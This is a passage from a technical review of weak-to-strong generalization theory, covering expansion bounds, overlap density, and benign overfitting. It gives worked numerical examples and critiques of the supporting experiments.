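so each extra percentage point of disagreement adds about 29 points to the bound. If the student had disagreed with 13% of the pseudolabels instead of 12%, the bound would have been worse than random guessing. The theorem also stops applying if the student is non-robust at more than about 2% of these reviews. The bound for positive reviews is sturdier, since an extra point of disagreement adds only about three points.

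The appendix gives average accuracies, in percent, for the rule and for two kinds of student:

| Test reviews | Share of all reviews | Rule | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, covered | 4% | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, covered | 2% | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, uncovered | 46% | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive, uncovered | 48% | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |

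The bag-of-words student copied the rule and labeled every uncovered review negative, which gave it an overall accuracy of 50.1%. The SentenceBERT students reached 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels. The SentenceBERT result is strong evidence of coverage expansion, and it doesn't depend on the measured values of *c*.

### How far to trust the measurements

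The biggest gap in the evidence concerns robustness. Lang and colleagues leave the share of non-robust reviews out of all their bounds, because they wanted to focus on expansion. We can see the danger by doing the same for the bag-of-words student. It is right on every correctly labelled review, and also on every rewrite from step 3, because each rewrite contains the keyword that gives the right answer. Its ratio is therefore 1 and its disagreement is 0. With a supervisor's error of 0.11, Theorem B.1 would put the student's error at

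(0 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.22) ≈ −0.14,

which is impossible. The theorem itself is sound, but this student is far from robust, and the calculation ignores this. A student that relies on keywords can thus appear to have excellent expansion.

The SentenceBERT students classify most uncovered reviews correctly, so they cannot rely on the keywords alone. Their bound on covered negative reviews would stay below the rule's error of 0.11 even if they were non-robust at up to about a quarter of those reviews. But because the experiment measured ordinary expansion, they would have to be fully robust at all the others. We can't say whether they were without measuring their robustness.

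Searching only five students can also make the estimate of *c* too high. If 1% of the students that training could produce had a ratio of 0.3, five independent draws would miss all of them 95% of the time. These five were not independent, because their training sets shared most of their reviews. This matters a great deal for a claim about the whole hypothesis class, but less for a claim about only these five students, because the proof applies expansion only to the set belonging to the student in question. With a disagreement of 0.12, the bound on covered negative reviews would not show any correction if the true *c* were below about 0.58.

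The oracle misses neighbours, which causes an error in the other direction, but nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out. The check on the rewrites may also add an upward error. The classifier used for the check had an error of 10.6% and appears to have used the same SentenceBERT embeddings as the students. It would have rejected negative rewrites that look positive in those embeddings, which are the ones the students would be most likely to get wrong. It could also have mistakenly accepted rewrites whose sentiment had changed. Human judges, or a model with a different representation, would have been safer.

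The reported errors are also slightly inconsistent. The main results give 0.04 as the largest error on covered negative reviews in five runs, but the appendix gives an average of 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.014. Five runs with that average and spread must include one with an error of at least 0.05. The two figures may come from different samples of reviews. The students clearly corrected the rule on average, but the worst run may not have been below the bound of 0.05.

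The closeness of the bounds to the true errors is also weaker support than it seems. A fully robust student gives each rewrite the same label as the original, so its accuracy on the rewrites equals its accuracy on the wrongly labelled reviews. The ratio then already contains enough information to calculate the student's error, and Theorem B.1 recovers that error exactly. A close match therefore shows that the students treated reviews and their rewrites similarly, but not that someone could have predicted the students' accuracy before training them and checking their answers.

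The experiment covers one dataset, one rule and one embedding, and its two classes allow only two comparisons between a bound and the supervisor's error. A keyword rule is an especially favourable supervisor for this theory. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited in scope and that their search is a heuristic.

### Later tests

At least one later study has repeated the calculation on different data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) trains a network to outline densely packed cell nuclei in images of brain tissue, using automatically generated labels. It defines neighbours by closeness in feature space and computes *c* with the formula of Lang and colleagues. The student's error was 0.17, lower than that of its pseudolabels, and the bound was 0.32. The bound is nearly twice the observed error,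 though the paper describes this as good agreement. A bound of 0.32 would have guaranteed a correction only if more than 32% of the pseudolabels were wrong.

Work on language models has mostly used expansion as an assumption or an explanation. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the bound to explain that discarding a supervisor's low-confidence labels helps because it lowers the supervisor's error. This explanation requires *c* to be large enough, and discarding labels may also change *c*.

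In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) study models that score each step in a chain of reasoning about biology. They derive an error bound by assuming a softer form of robust expansion, in which each label has a probability of being correct. To choose training data, they look at each step's 20 nearest neighbours by sentence embedding among steps about similar genes. This avoids the empty graph, because every step has a nearest neighbour in the sample, however distant.

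But the score that Chan and colleagues compute for these neighbours measures agreement among several automated labellers, not expansion. For each step, the score is 1 minus the variance of their labels. If five labellers all agree, it is 1, and if they split four to one, it is 0.84. Because it is also 1 when all five make the same mistake, a cluster of shared errors can get a perfect score even though *c* would be close to zero there.

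No published study appears to have measured expansion for a large language model fine-tuned on a weaker language model's labels, the case Burns and colleagues studied. The first difficulty would be building the oracle. A small language model has no keyword to swap, so researchers would have to generate paraphrases and query the supervisor until its label changed. If 2% of the paraphrases of a wrongly labelled input received the correct label, this would take about 50 attempts per input on average. If no paraphrase changes the label, the input may belong to a cluster of errors, and the test should count it as part of one rather than drop it.

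Such a test would also have to measure the students' robustness on many paraphrases of each input and estimate robust expansion to match. It would need correct labels for the paraphrases from a source that does not share the student's representation. Random retraining would be a poor way to find the smallest ratio, so researchers could instead train some students to fit the supervisor's labels while getting the paraphrases wrong. This deliberate search for bad students is more important because the VC dimension of a network with billions of weights is far too large for Theorem 5.1 to help.

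The most informative version would compare several tasks. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students recovered much more of the performance gap on language datasets than on reward modelling. If expansion explains the difference, *c* should be clearly lower on reward modelling when the supervisor's error is similar.

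## Data points that contain both easy and hard patterns

Measuring expansion requires correct labels and a way to generate neighbours, so it doesn't help much when deciding which data to collect. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Changho Shin, John Cooper and Frederic Sala propose a property of the data that we might be able to estimate without correct labels. They argue that a student outperforms its supervisor when enough inputs contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can use and a hard pattern that only the student can use.

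Suppose a small supervisor judges film reviews by plain words such as "dull", while the student can also learn from indirect remarks such as "I checked my watch more often than the screen". If a review contains both, the supervisor labels it negative because of "dull". From enough reviews like this, the student learns to associate the remark with negative reviews. It can then classify a review that contains the remark but no plain word, where the supervisor can only guess.

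### Overlap density

Shin and colleagues write each input as x = [x_easy, x_hard] and assume that the supervisor's prediction does not depend on x_hard. Ignoring inputs with neither pattern, they divide the data into three groups:

- *easy-only* inputs, where x_hard is zero
- *hard-only* inputs, where x_easy is zero
- *overlap* inputs, which contain both patterns.

*Overlap density* is the share of overlap inputs in a dataset. The supervisor has an error of ε₁ on easy-only and overlap inputs and a much larger error, ε₂, on hard-only inputs. The theorem requires both errors to be at most one half within each true class.

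Taken literally, the zeros conflict with that limit, because a supervisor that received only zeros would give every hard-only input the same label and so mislabel all of those in one class. In their simulations, Shin and colleagues add random noise to both parts of the input, which makes the supervisor's labels for hard-only inputs guesses.

### From expansion to a bound on hard-only inputs

The theorem applies the neighbour argument of Lang and colleagues to two particular sets. It assumes that correctly labelled overlap inputs expand to wrongly labelled hard-only inputs of the same true class, with parameters *c* and *q*. Let *h* be the student's true error on hard-only inputs and *d* its disagreement with the pseudolabels there. Among correctly labelled overlap inputs, let *m* be the share that the student gets wrong and *n* the share at which it is not robust. Then

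h ≤ d + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − m − n).

The proof for a student that is either fully robust or not robust at each input has three steps:

1. The student is both right and robust on at least a share 1 − *m* − *n* of the correctly labelled overlap inputs. A condition on the student, that it disagrees or is not robust on at most 1 − *q* − ε₁ of all overlap inputs, makes this set large enough to expand.
2. By expansion, the set's neighbours include at least a share *c*(1 − *m* − *n*) of the wrongly labelled hard-only inputs. As in the earlier proof, robustness means that the student corrects the supervisor on these.
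3. If the student corrects a share *b* of the wrong hard-only labels, its error on hard-only inputs is at most *d* + ε₂ − 2ε₂*b*, by the same counting as in the earlier theorem. Substituting the share from step 2 for *b* gives the bound.

For a perfect, fully robust student, *d* = ε₂ and the bound is 2ε₂(1 − *c*). This is below the supervisor's error only if *c* is above one half.

The theorem does not contain overlap density, although Shin and colleagues present it as showing that this density governs the gain. The parameter *c* compares a share of one set with a share of another, so a dataset with 3% overlap can have the same bound as one with 30%. The role of density is supported by a separate, informal argument about learning. Since the labels on hard-only inputs are mostly noise, the student has to learn the hard pattern from overlap inputs, so the number of those inputs matters, not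 the size of the whole training set.

### When the overlap disappears

Take 1,000 negative reviews, of which 500 are easy-only, 200 hard-only and 300 overlap, with ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would make 80 errors on the 800 reviews with plain words and 100 on the hard-only ones, an error of 18%. Now suppose that *c* = 0.9 and a fully robust student gets every correctly labelled overlap review right. If it disagrees with half of the hard-only labels, the theorem gives

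h ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1,

or at most 20 errors on those 200 reviews. With the same 80 errors elsewhere, its overall error is at most 10%.

To see the effect of density, we need a model of how the student learns. Suppose there are 100 equally common indirect remarks, and each overlap or hard-only review contains one. The student has 1,000 training reviews covering both classes. For each remark, it takes the majority label among the overlap reviews that contain it, and guesses if there is a tie or no such review. It copies the supervisor on reviews with plain words. The supervisor's errors on overlap reviews are independent of the remark. If hard-only reviews stay at 20% and easy-only reviews replace the missing overlap, the expected errors are roughly as follows:

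| Overlap share | Overlap reviews per remark | Student's error on hard-only reviews | Student's overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 24% | 12.8% |
| 3% | 0.3 | 40% | 15.9% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 46% | 17.2% |
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 18.0% |

The supervisor's error is 18% in every row, so the gain disappears as the overlap does. But with 10,000 training reviews, a 3% share would again give three reviews per remark, and the overall error would return to 9.5%. More data can make up for a low density, unless there is no overlap.

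Shin and colleagues also adapt Theorem B.3 of Lang and colleagues to a supervisor that abstains on hard-only inputs. The adapted bound uses the student's disagreement with the supervisor and the supervisor's error, both measured on overlap inputs. In our example, both are 0.1 for a perfect, fully robust student, so for small *q* its error on hard-only inputs is at most 0.1/(0.9 × 0.9), or about 12%. The student can therefore still learn to classify hard-only inputs when the supervisor's useless labels on them are discarded.

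### Finding overlap inputs

Real inputs don't come divided into easy and hard parts, so the detection algorithm has to infer the groups:

1. Record the supervisor's confidence in its label for every input. Sort these values and use change-point detection, a method for finding where the statistics of a sequence shift, to choose a threshold. Call every input below it hard-only.
2. For each remaining input, find its greatest similarity to any input in the hard-only group. Choose a second threshold in the same way, and call the inputs above it overlap and the rest easy-only.

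The intuition for the second step in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, 2025) is that overlap inputs should lie closer to hard-only inputs than easy-only inputs do, because they share some of the hard features. For example, if an easy-only input is (1, 0), an overlap input is (1, 1) and a hard-only input is (0, 1), the inner product with the hard-only input is 0 for the easy-only input and 1 for the overlap input.

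With noise, the two scores can come out in the wrong order. Shin and colleagues prove a bound on this for inputs from normal distributions. If *v* is the noise variance in each of *k* dimensions and *M* is the squared length of the average hard pattern, the chance that an easy-only input scores at least as high as an overlap input is at most

exp(−min[3M²/(16kv² + 18vM), M/(8v)]).

In Shin and colleagues' simulations, *k* is 40 and *v* is 5, so *M* would have to be about 180 to bring the bound down to 5%. The hard features would then average about 3 in each of the 20 hard dimensions, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2. The result applies to scores computed against a single hard-only input, but the algorithm takes the maximum over all hard-only inputs. On real data, they replaced the inner product with cosine similarity between a network's last-layer activations, after also trying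 averages, medians and distances.

### Choosing between data sources

Someone with several sources of unlabelled data and a limited budget could use the detector to decide where to sample. Shin and colleagues treat this as a *bandit problem*, in which each choice both earns a reward and reveals something about the source. They sample every source once, then repeatedly choose the one with the highest value of

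estimated overlap density + √(2 ln T / n),

where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is how often they have already chosen that source. The second term favours sources they have rarely tried. With *T* = 25, a source with an estimated density of 0.9 that they have chosen 21 times scores about 1.45, and one with a density of 0.1 that they have chosen four times scores 1.37. They would choose the first again, but only narrowly.

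They prove that after *t* rounds with *K* sources, the expected gap between the best source's density and the density of the data collected is at most proportional to √(K ln T / t). Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. But the constant matters at realistic sizes. The leading term in their proof is 2√(2K ln T / t), which is about 1.4 for two sources and 25 rounds, although the gap can never exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 15,000 rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the detector's counts are right on average, and it applies to overlap density, not the student's accuracy.

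### Experiments

In the simulations, supervisor and student were both logistic regressions, and the supervisor had no access to the hard features. As the number of overlap inputs rose, the student improved most on hard-only inputs, as the account predicts. Adding easy-only inputs instead did not help on hard-only inputs, and adding hard-only inputs did not help either, because their labels were too noisy. However, the student in the main simulation trained only on the overlap inputs, so its training set grew along with the overlap share.

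For the language-model experiments, the supervisor was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion, of which only a final linear layer was trained. Shin and colleagues ran the detector on 19 datasets. For each dataset, they then built training sets of a fixed size in which the share of detected overlap ranged from 0% to 100%. The average counts for five of the datasets show how much the groups vary:

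| Dataset | Inputs | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap | Overlap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 5,000 | 744 | 407 | 3,850 | 77% |
| DREAM (questions about dialogues) | 2,541 | 261 | 777 | 1,504 | 59% |
| QuaRTz (questions about cause and effect) | 833 | 302 | 185 | 347 | 42% |
| Anthropic's chatbot preferences | 5,000 | 296 | 2,729 | 1,976 | 40% |
| Social IQa (questions about social situations) | 5,000 | 998 | 2,424 | 1,578 | 32% |

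In general, the student's accuracy rose with the share of detected overlap. On Amazon reviews, it approached that of a student trained on correct labels. On DREAM, it was close to the supervisor's, and on QuaRTz there was too little overlap for an effective gain. On the chatbot preferences, the plotted accuracies, including the ceiling, were all between about 50% and 52%, so the student had almost no room to improve, however much overlap the detector found.

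The range of outcomes was similar on nine datasets where the supervisor was Snorkel, a program that combines several noisy rules into one label, and the student was a small neural network. The detector was much less stable on some of these. On IMDb reviews, it found an average of 4,485 overlap inputs out of 10,000, but the standard deviation across 20 random seeds was 2,621.

To test data selection, Shin and colleagues split each language dataset into one source with 90% detected overlap and another with 10%. After 25 rounds, their method had collected more overlap data than random sampling on Amazon reviews and DREAM, and its students were more accurate, by at most about one percentage point on Amazon reviews and three on DREAM. A 2024 workshop version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* reported a gain of 2.4 points over random sampling on one benchmark. Shin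 and colleagues do not always expect such gains, because some datasets have few overlap inputs and the detector can be too noisy to find them.

Social IQa illustrates both problems. Drawing equally from the two sources should give an overlap share of 50%, but the running estimates stayed below 40%. The detector set its thresholds on batches of about 60 inputs and evidently did not reproduce the groups it had found in the full dataset. Students trained only on the detected overlap inputs reached about 55–59% accuracy, compared with 57–58% for students trained on everything collected, so keeping only the overlap brought no clear benefit. It helped slightly on Amazon reviews, where accuracy was about 92% with overlap inputs alone and 91% with everything. Keeping only the overlap discards far more data on Social IQa, which may explain the difference.

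### Whether the detector finds the mechanism

A conference poster for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* calls the extent of overlap "predictive" of weak-to-strong generalization. The experiments on real data show that the detected inputs are often good to train on, but it is less clear that this is because they contain both easy and hard patterns.

The main problem is that the training sets without overlap contain both easy-only and low-confidence inputs. On DREAM, about 75% of the inputs in this mixture are low-confidence. If the supervisor is wrong on half of the low-confidence inputs and 20% of the others, moving from no overlap to all overlap reduces the share of wrong labels from about 42% to 20%. The student would probably improve even if the similarity score were meaningless, because the first step of the detector has already removed the worst labels. In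 the simulations, too, mistakenly including hard-only inputs did far more damage than including a few easy-only ones.

Shin and colleagues tested whether overlap is a property of the data or of a particular model. They detected overlap with a neural network, then trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the resulting data. The trend was similar, which suggests that the detected inputs are useful to more than one kind of student. The problem with confidence remains, however, because both students learnt from the same supervisor's labels and the same low-confidence inputs were left out.

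The account is also hard to refute with these experiments. Shin and colleagues expect a student to fail if there is too little overlap or if the detector is too noisy, and on real data nobody knows how noisy it is. They could therefore attribute a failure despite high detected overlap to detection error. Change-point detection, when set to find one threshold, also returns one even if the scores contain no real groups. And if the researchers chose cosine similarity because it produced better students, the trend is partly a result of that choice.

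A fairer comparison would keep the number of low-confidence inputs fixed and replace only easy-only inputs with overlap inputs whose labels are equally accurate. It would also report accuracy on low-confidence test inputs separately. If the mechanism is right, the gain should appear mostly on those inputs, as it did in the simulations, but the language-model results include only overall accuracy.

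## A student that fits near-random labels and still classifies correctly

In the neighbour arguments, a student corrects its supervisor by leaving some wrong labels unfitted. A large enough network can fit them all, and *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves, for a simplified model, that such a student can still outperform its supervisor. As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, which is random guessing between two classes. The student fits every pseudolabel exactly, yet its accuracy can approach 100%.

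This is consistent with the rule that a student's accuracy can exceed its supervisor's by no more than the rate at which they disagree. If the supervisor is wrong on nearly half of new inputs and the student on almost none, they must disagree on nearly half of them. They agree completely only on the training examples. We therefore need to explain why fitting wrong labels exactly can have so little effect on new inputs.

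### One hundred memorized reviews

Suppose there are 100 film reviews, and the right answer for each is +1 or −1. All the reviews have a shared feature, which equals the right answer for each review. Each review also has a private feature that equals 10 in that review and 0 in all others. It stands for the rare words and names that make the review unique. The supervisor labels 56 reviews correctly.

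A linear student has 101 weights and 100 labels to fit, so many solutions fit exactly. The minimum-norm solution gives the shared feature a weight of

(56 − 44)/(100 + 10²) = 0.06.

The private features make up the difference between the shared feature's contribution and the label. For a positive review with a correct label, the shared feature contributes 0.06 and the private one 0.94, which add up to 1. With a wrong label, they contribute 0.06 and −1.06, which add up to −1.

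A new review has a private feature that the student never saw in training, so that feature has zero weight. The prediction depends only on the shared feature, and is 0.06 for a positive review and −0.06 for a negative one. These values are tiny, but their signs are always right, so the student makes no mistakes on new reviews even though it has memorized 44 wrong labels. This is a simple case of benign overfitting.

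In practice, a new input overlaps slightly with many old ones. Each overlap adds a small part of a memorized label to the student's output, whether that label is right or wrong. Wu and Sahai's model includes these overlaps, and the student succeeds if the shared signal is larger than their combined effect.

### A few strong features among many weak ones

Wu and Sahai represent each input as a long list of independent, normally distributed features with mean zero. The correct label is the sign of one of them, the true feature. The supervisor is the minimum-norm linear model that fits *n* correct labels exactly. The student is fitted the same way to *n*^*u* pseudolabels on fresh inputs, so *u* = 1 gives it as many labels as the supervisor had, and *u* = 2 gives it the square of that number.

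The features have only two levels of variance, set by three numbers:

- *p* sets the number of features, *n*^*p*. It is above 1, so there are more features than correct labels.
- *r* sets the number of high-variance, or *favoured*, features, *n*^*r*. It is at least 0 and below 1.
- *q* sets the favoured features' combined share of the total variance, *n*^(−*q*). It is above 0 and below *p* − *r*.

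Each favoured feature then has variance of about *n*^(*p* − *q* − *r*), and every other feature has variance of about 1. The minimum-norm rule makes the student rely more on the favoured features because a small weight on a feature with large values changes the prediction a lot.

The supervisor and student have their own values of *p*, *q* and *r*. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, and the true feature is favoured in both. Suppose the values are as follows:

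| | *p* | *q* | *r* | Features if *n* = 10,000 | Variance of a favoured feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 100 million | 40 |
| Student | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 630 million | 1,585 |

Both models have about six favoured features. The student has more features in total, but its main advantage is that the true feature stands out much more.

### Survival and contamination

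A trained model's score for a new input has two parts. One comes from the true feature, and its typical size is the *survival*, the amount of true signal left in the weights. Everything else in the score is unrelated to the right answer. The typical size of that part is the *contamination*. The model's accuracy depends only on their ratio:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan(survival/contamination).

The formula comes from writing the score as *Sa* + *Cb*, where *S* is the survival, *C* is the contamination, and *a* and *b* are independent standard normal variables. The right answer is the sign of *a*, so the model is wrong when the score and *a* have opposite signs. The point (*a*, *b*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the model is wrong only when it falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(*C*/*S*). Together the wedges take up arctan(*C*/*S*)/π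 of the full circle, so the accuracy is 1 − arctan(*C*/*S*)/π.

Accuracy is about 53% at a ratio of 0.1, 75% at a ratio of 1, and 97% at a ratio of 10. The absolute size of the survival doesn't matter, so a weight of 0.06 was enough for the film reviews.

### Why the signal adds up and the errors do not

With so many features, any two inputs are nearly orthogonal, and all inputs have about the same length. The minimum-norm weight on a feature is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of the label times the feature's value over the training examples. We can work through this sum for *n* = 10,000, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation.

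1. The supervisor trains on 10,000 correct labels. For the true feature, every term in the sum is positive, with an average of about 0.8, so the total is about 8,000. For any other feature, the terms have random signs and the total is typically about √10,000 = 100.
2. We multiply each total by the feature's variance to find its effect on the score, once for the size of the weight and once for the size of the feature. The survival is about 8,000 × 40 = 320,000. The other features contribute only 100 each, but there are 100 million of them. Independent contributions add in squares, so the contamination is 100 × √100,000,000 = 1,000,000.
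3. The ratio is about 0.32, and the supervisor's accuracy is about 60%.
4. Its pseudolabels therefore have a correlation of about 0.24 with the true feature. The rest of what determines them is spread over 100 million other features, and the correlation with a typical one of these is about 0.00008.
5. The student now trains on 10,000 pseudolabels. Its total for the true feature is about 0.24 × 10,000 = 2,400. For a typical other feature, the supervisor's errors add only about 0.8, which is lost in the chance variation of about 100.
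6. The student's survival is 2,400 × 1,585 ≈ 3.8 million. Its contamination is 100 × √630,000,000 ≈ 2.5 million. The ratio is about 1.5, so its accuracy is about 81%.

The supervisor's errors are a fixed function of the input, like those of the keyword rule, but they are spread so thinly that they affect the student like random noise. The true signal in each pseudolabel is weak but always points in the same direction, so the total signal grows in proportion to the number of labels, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

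### When the student succeeds

For large *n*, the powers of *n* decide the outcome. Write *p*′, *q*′ and *r*′ for the supervisor's values. The same steps show that its ratio of survival to contamination is proportional to *n*^(−*δ*/2), where

δ = 2(q′ + r′) − p′ − 1.

If *δ* is positive, the supervisor approaches random guessing. The student's ratio has two limits, because its contamination comes from both the ordinary features and the other favoured ones. It is proportional to the smaller of

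n^((u + p − 2(q + r) − δ)/2) and n^((u − r − δ)/2).

Wu and Sahai prove that their model has a phase in which the student's accuracy approaches 1 and another in which it approaches 1/2. The following conditions come from the scaling calculation above, not from the wording of their theorems, which may be narrower:

- *The supervisor is close to guessing:* δ > 0.
- *The simple rule for the weights holds:* u < q + r. Beyond this point, there are so many training inputs that their overlaps in the favoured features, added together, exceed an input's own squared length.
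- *The student succeeds:* u > 2(q + r) − p + δ and u > r + δ.
- *The student guesses:* u is below either of those two limits.

In our example, *δ* = 3.2 − 2 − 1 = 0.2, so the student needs *u* to be above 2.8 − 2.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 and above 0.4. The change comes at *u* = 0.8, and the calculation covers values up to 1.4. The student needs fewer pseudolabels than the supervisor had correct labels. By *u* = 1.2, its ratio has grown to *n*^0.2.

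With correct labels, the limit would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. Because the supervisor's accuracy is poor, each pseudolabel adds only about 0.24 to the total for the true feature when *n* = 10,000, while each correct label adds about 0.8. The student therefore needs about (0.8/0.24)² ≈ 11 times as many pseudolabels as correct ones to reach a given accuracy, and this multiple grows in proportion to *n*^0.2.

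Wu and Sahai also conjecture that with enough pseudolabels, the student would reproduce the supervisor's answers on new inputs as well as on the training examples, and the gain would disappear.

### Fifty examples instead of infinitely many

The two phases are sharp only in the limit. Wu and Sahai ran simulations with *n* = 50, where 50^0.1 is only about 1.5. A quantity that grows as *n*^0.1 has therefore hardly begun to separate success from failure. We can estimate how slowly the phases emerge by keeping the constants in the calculation and allowing for the overlap between inputs:

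| *n* | Student's features | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, *u* = 0.6 | Student, *u* = 1 | Student, *u* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,500 | 65% | 60% | 68% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 630 million | 60% | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| 100 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 54% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

These are rough estimates, not Wu and Sahai's simulation results. At *n* = 50, the supervisor is well above chance and the student gains between three and seven points in the last two columns. Accuracy changes smoothly with *u*, including at 0.8. The near-random supervisor and near-perfect student appear together only at sizes far beyond any real model. The theorem shows no fixed limit on how much a student can gain in this model, but it is a poor guide to the gain to expect from a given dataset.

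The results also cover *multilabel classification*, in which each input can have several labels. From this case, Wu and Sahai conclude that it is better to train the student on the supervisor's *logits*, its raw scores, rather than its labels when the logits are available. Logits of 0.1 and 5 produce the same label, but the first shows that the supervisor was nearly undecided. Wu and Sahai expect their methods to extend to ordinary classification with more than two classes, and as a step towards this they prove an inequality about the largest of several correlated normal variables.

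### From 0.40 to 0.16

The supervisor doesn't have to be close to guessing for this kind of correction to work. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which the right answer is a number, *y*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's main feature is a noisy version of *y*,

√0.6 × y + √0.4 × ζ,

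where *ζ* is independent noise, also with variance 1. The student's main feature is *y* itself. Both models also have a very large number of other features that contain only noise.

With enough correct labels, the supervisor learns to predict about 0.6*y* + 0.49*ζ*. Its error is 0.4*y* − 0.49*ζ*, and its squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student then trains on these predictions. Its main feature contains no *ζ*, so that feature can fit only the 0.6*y*. The student fits the remaining 0.49*ζ* almost exactly with its noise features, which act like the private features in the film reviews. That part of the fit has almost no effect on new inputs, so the student predicts about 0.6*y* on them, and its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16.

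More generally, if *y* accounts for a share *η* of the variance in the supervisor's main feature, the squared error falls from 1 − *η* to (1 − *η*)². Here it falls by 0.24, which equals the student's squared disagreement with the supervisor on new inputs. Charikar and colleagues proved this equality for linear students that can represent the truth.

The figures 0.40 and 0.16 are squared errors, not shares of wrong answers. If both models only had to predict whether *y* was positive, the supervisor would be wrong about 22% of the time. The student would almost never be wrong, because 0.6*y* has the same sign as *y*. Its remaining squared error comes from predictions that are too close to zero.

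The noise features must be numerous but not too large in total. Suppose the student has 1,000 pseudolabels and 10 million noise features, whose squares add up to 10 for each input. The memorized part then adds only about 0.00002 to the squared error on new inputs. The noise features also fit a small part of *y* during training, which lowers the student's prediction from 0.6*y* to about 0.594*y* and raises its error from 0.16 to about 0.165. If the squares added up to 1,000 instead, the noise features would fit half of what the student learns about *y*. The student would then predict about 0.3*y*, and its squared error of 0.49 would be worse than the supervisor's 0.40.

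### Which errors carry over to the student

Xue and colleagues derive the example from a general theorem about the representations of pretrained models. They keep each representation fixed and train a linear model on top of it. They split the representation into two parts. The *principal* part varies in the training sample much as it does among all inputs, so whatever the linear model learns from it carries over to new inputs. The remaining part can help the model memorize labels, but it has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

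The theorem compares the student with the same model trained on correct labels. Up to a term that vanishes as the sample grows, the average squared difference between their predictions is

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/m,

where *y* is the list of right answers for the *m* training inputs. P_w keeps the patterns in those answers that the supervisor can produce from its principal part, so I − P_w keeps what it misses. P_s then keeps only what the student could produce from its own principal part. An error carries over if the supervisor cannot avoid it and the student is able to learn it.

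In the example, the supervisor's error is 0.4*y* − 0.49*ζ*. The student's principal part is *y*, so it learns the first term and drops the second. If both models had the noisy main feature, the student would repeat the supervisor's predictions, with a squared error of 0.40.

For the student to fit its labels almost exactly and still beat its supervisor, Xue and colleagues require three things:

- The student's non-principal part must be large and even enough to fit any set of labels, and the penalty on its weights must be small by comparison.
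- The same student trained on correct labels must have almost no error.
- The quantity in the formula must be smaller than the supervisor's squared error by a fixed amount.

The student's squared error is then lower than the supervisor's by at least about that amount. The second condition is strong because it means the student's representation already contains almost everything needed for the task. Xue and colleagues note that the result extends to students that are imperfect even when trained on correct labels.

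The right answers appear in the formula, but an upper bound on it needs only the two representations. That bound depends on the size of P_s(I − P_w), the overlap between what the supervisor cannot express and what the student can. It can be calculated without any labels, so Xue and colleagues tested whether it predicts which supervisors produce the best students:

| Task | Student | Supervisors | What they trained |
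|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Final layer |
| Moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Final layer |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

In all three settings, a smaller overlap was strongly correlated with a lower student error. The overlap was also more informative about the error than the supervisor's size was. Some of the smaller transformers produced better students than larger ones, probably because they had trained for longer. Among the language models whose representations had up to 8,000 dimensions, size was only weakly related to the student's error, but the overlap still correlated with it.

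These tests support the idea that the two representations together determine which errors carry over. They are weaker evidence for benign overfitting, because the same formula also covers students that leave some labels unfitted. The measure also has two adjustable settings, one for which part of a representation counts as principal and one for regularization strength. For the fully trained language models, whose representations change during training, Xue and colleagues had to use the pretrained model's activations as a stand-in.

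### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption in both examples is that the supervisor's errors do not line up with anything the student finds easy to learn. We can see how much this matters by adding a second shared feature to the 100 film reviews. Suppose it is +1 for reviews that use superlatives and −1 for the rest, and that it is unrelated to the right answer. The supervisor is still right on 56 reviews, but its labels now match this feature on 70 of them. The student's weight on the true feature is 0.06, as before, and its weight on superlatives is

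(70 − 30)/200 = 0.20.

The larger weight always determines the sign, so the student labels new reviews by their superlatives and is right only half the time. The overfitting is no longer benign, although the supervisor is as accurate as before and the student still fits its training labels perfectly.

Real supervisors probably make both kinds of error. Burns and colleagues found that random errors do less harm than a weaker model's errors, and that their students often lost accuracy late in training. Both findings suggest that a weaker model's errors are not spread thinly. In the image networks of *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the amount of data determines whether overfitting is benign or harmful.

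Wu and Sahai's result also requires the student's features to favour the true labels before training begins. With the values in our example, the student would approach perfect accuracy if it trained on the supervisor's *n* correct labels, whereas the supervisor, trained on those same labels, does not. Pretraining might well produce such features for judging sentiment, which appears in a great deal of ordinary text, but it is less clear that it would for a task people rarely write about. The pseudolabels mainly identify which of the student's few favoured features to use, and a weak signal is enough for that.

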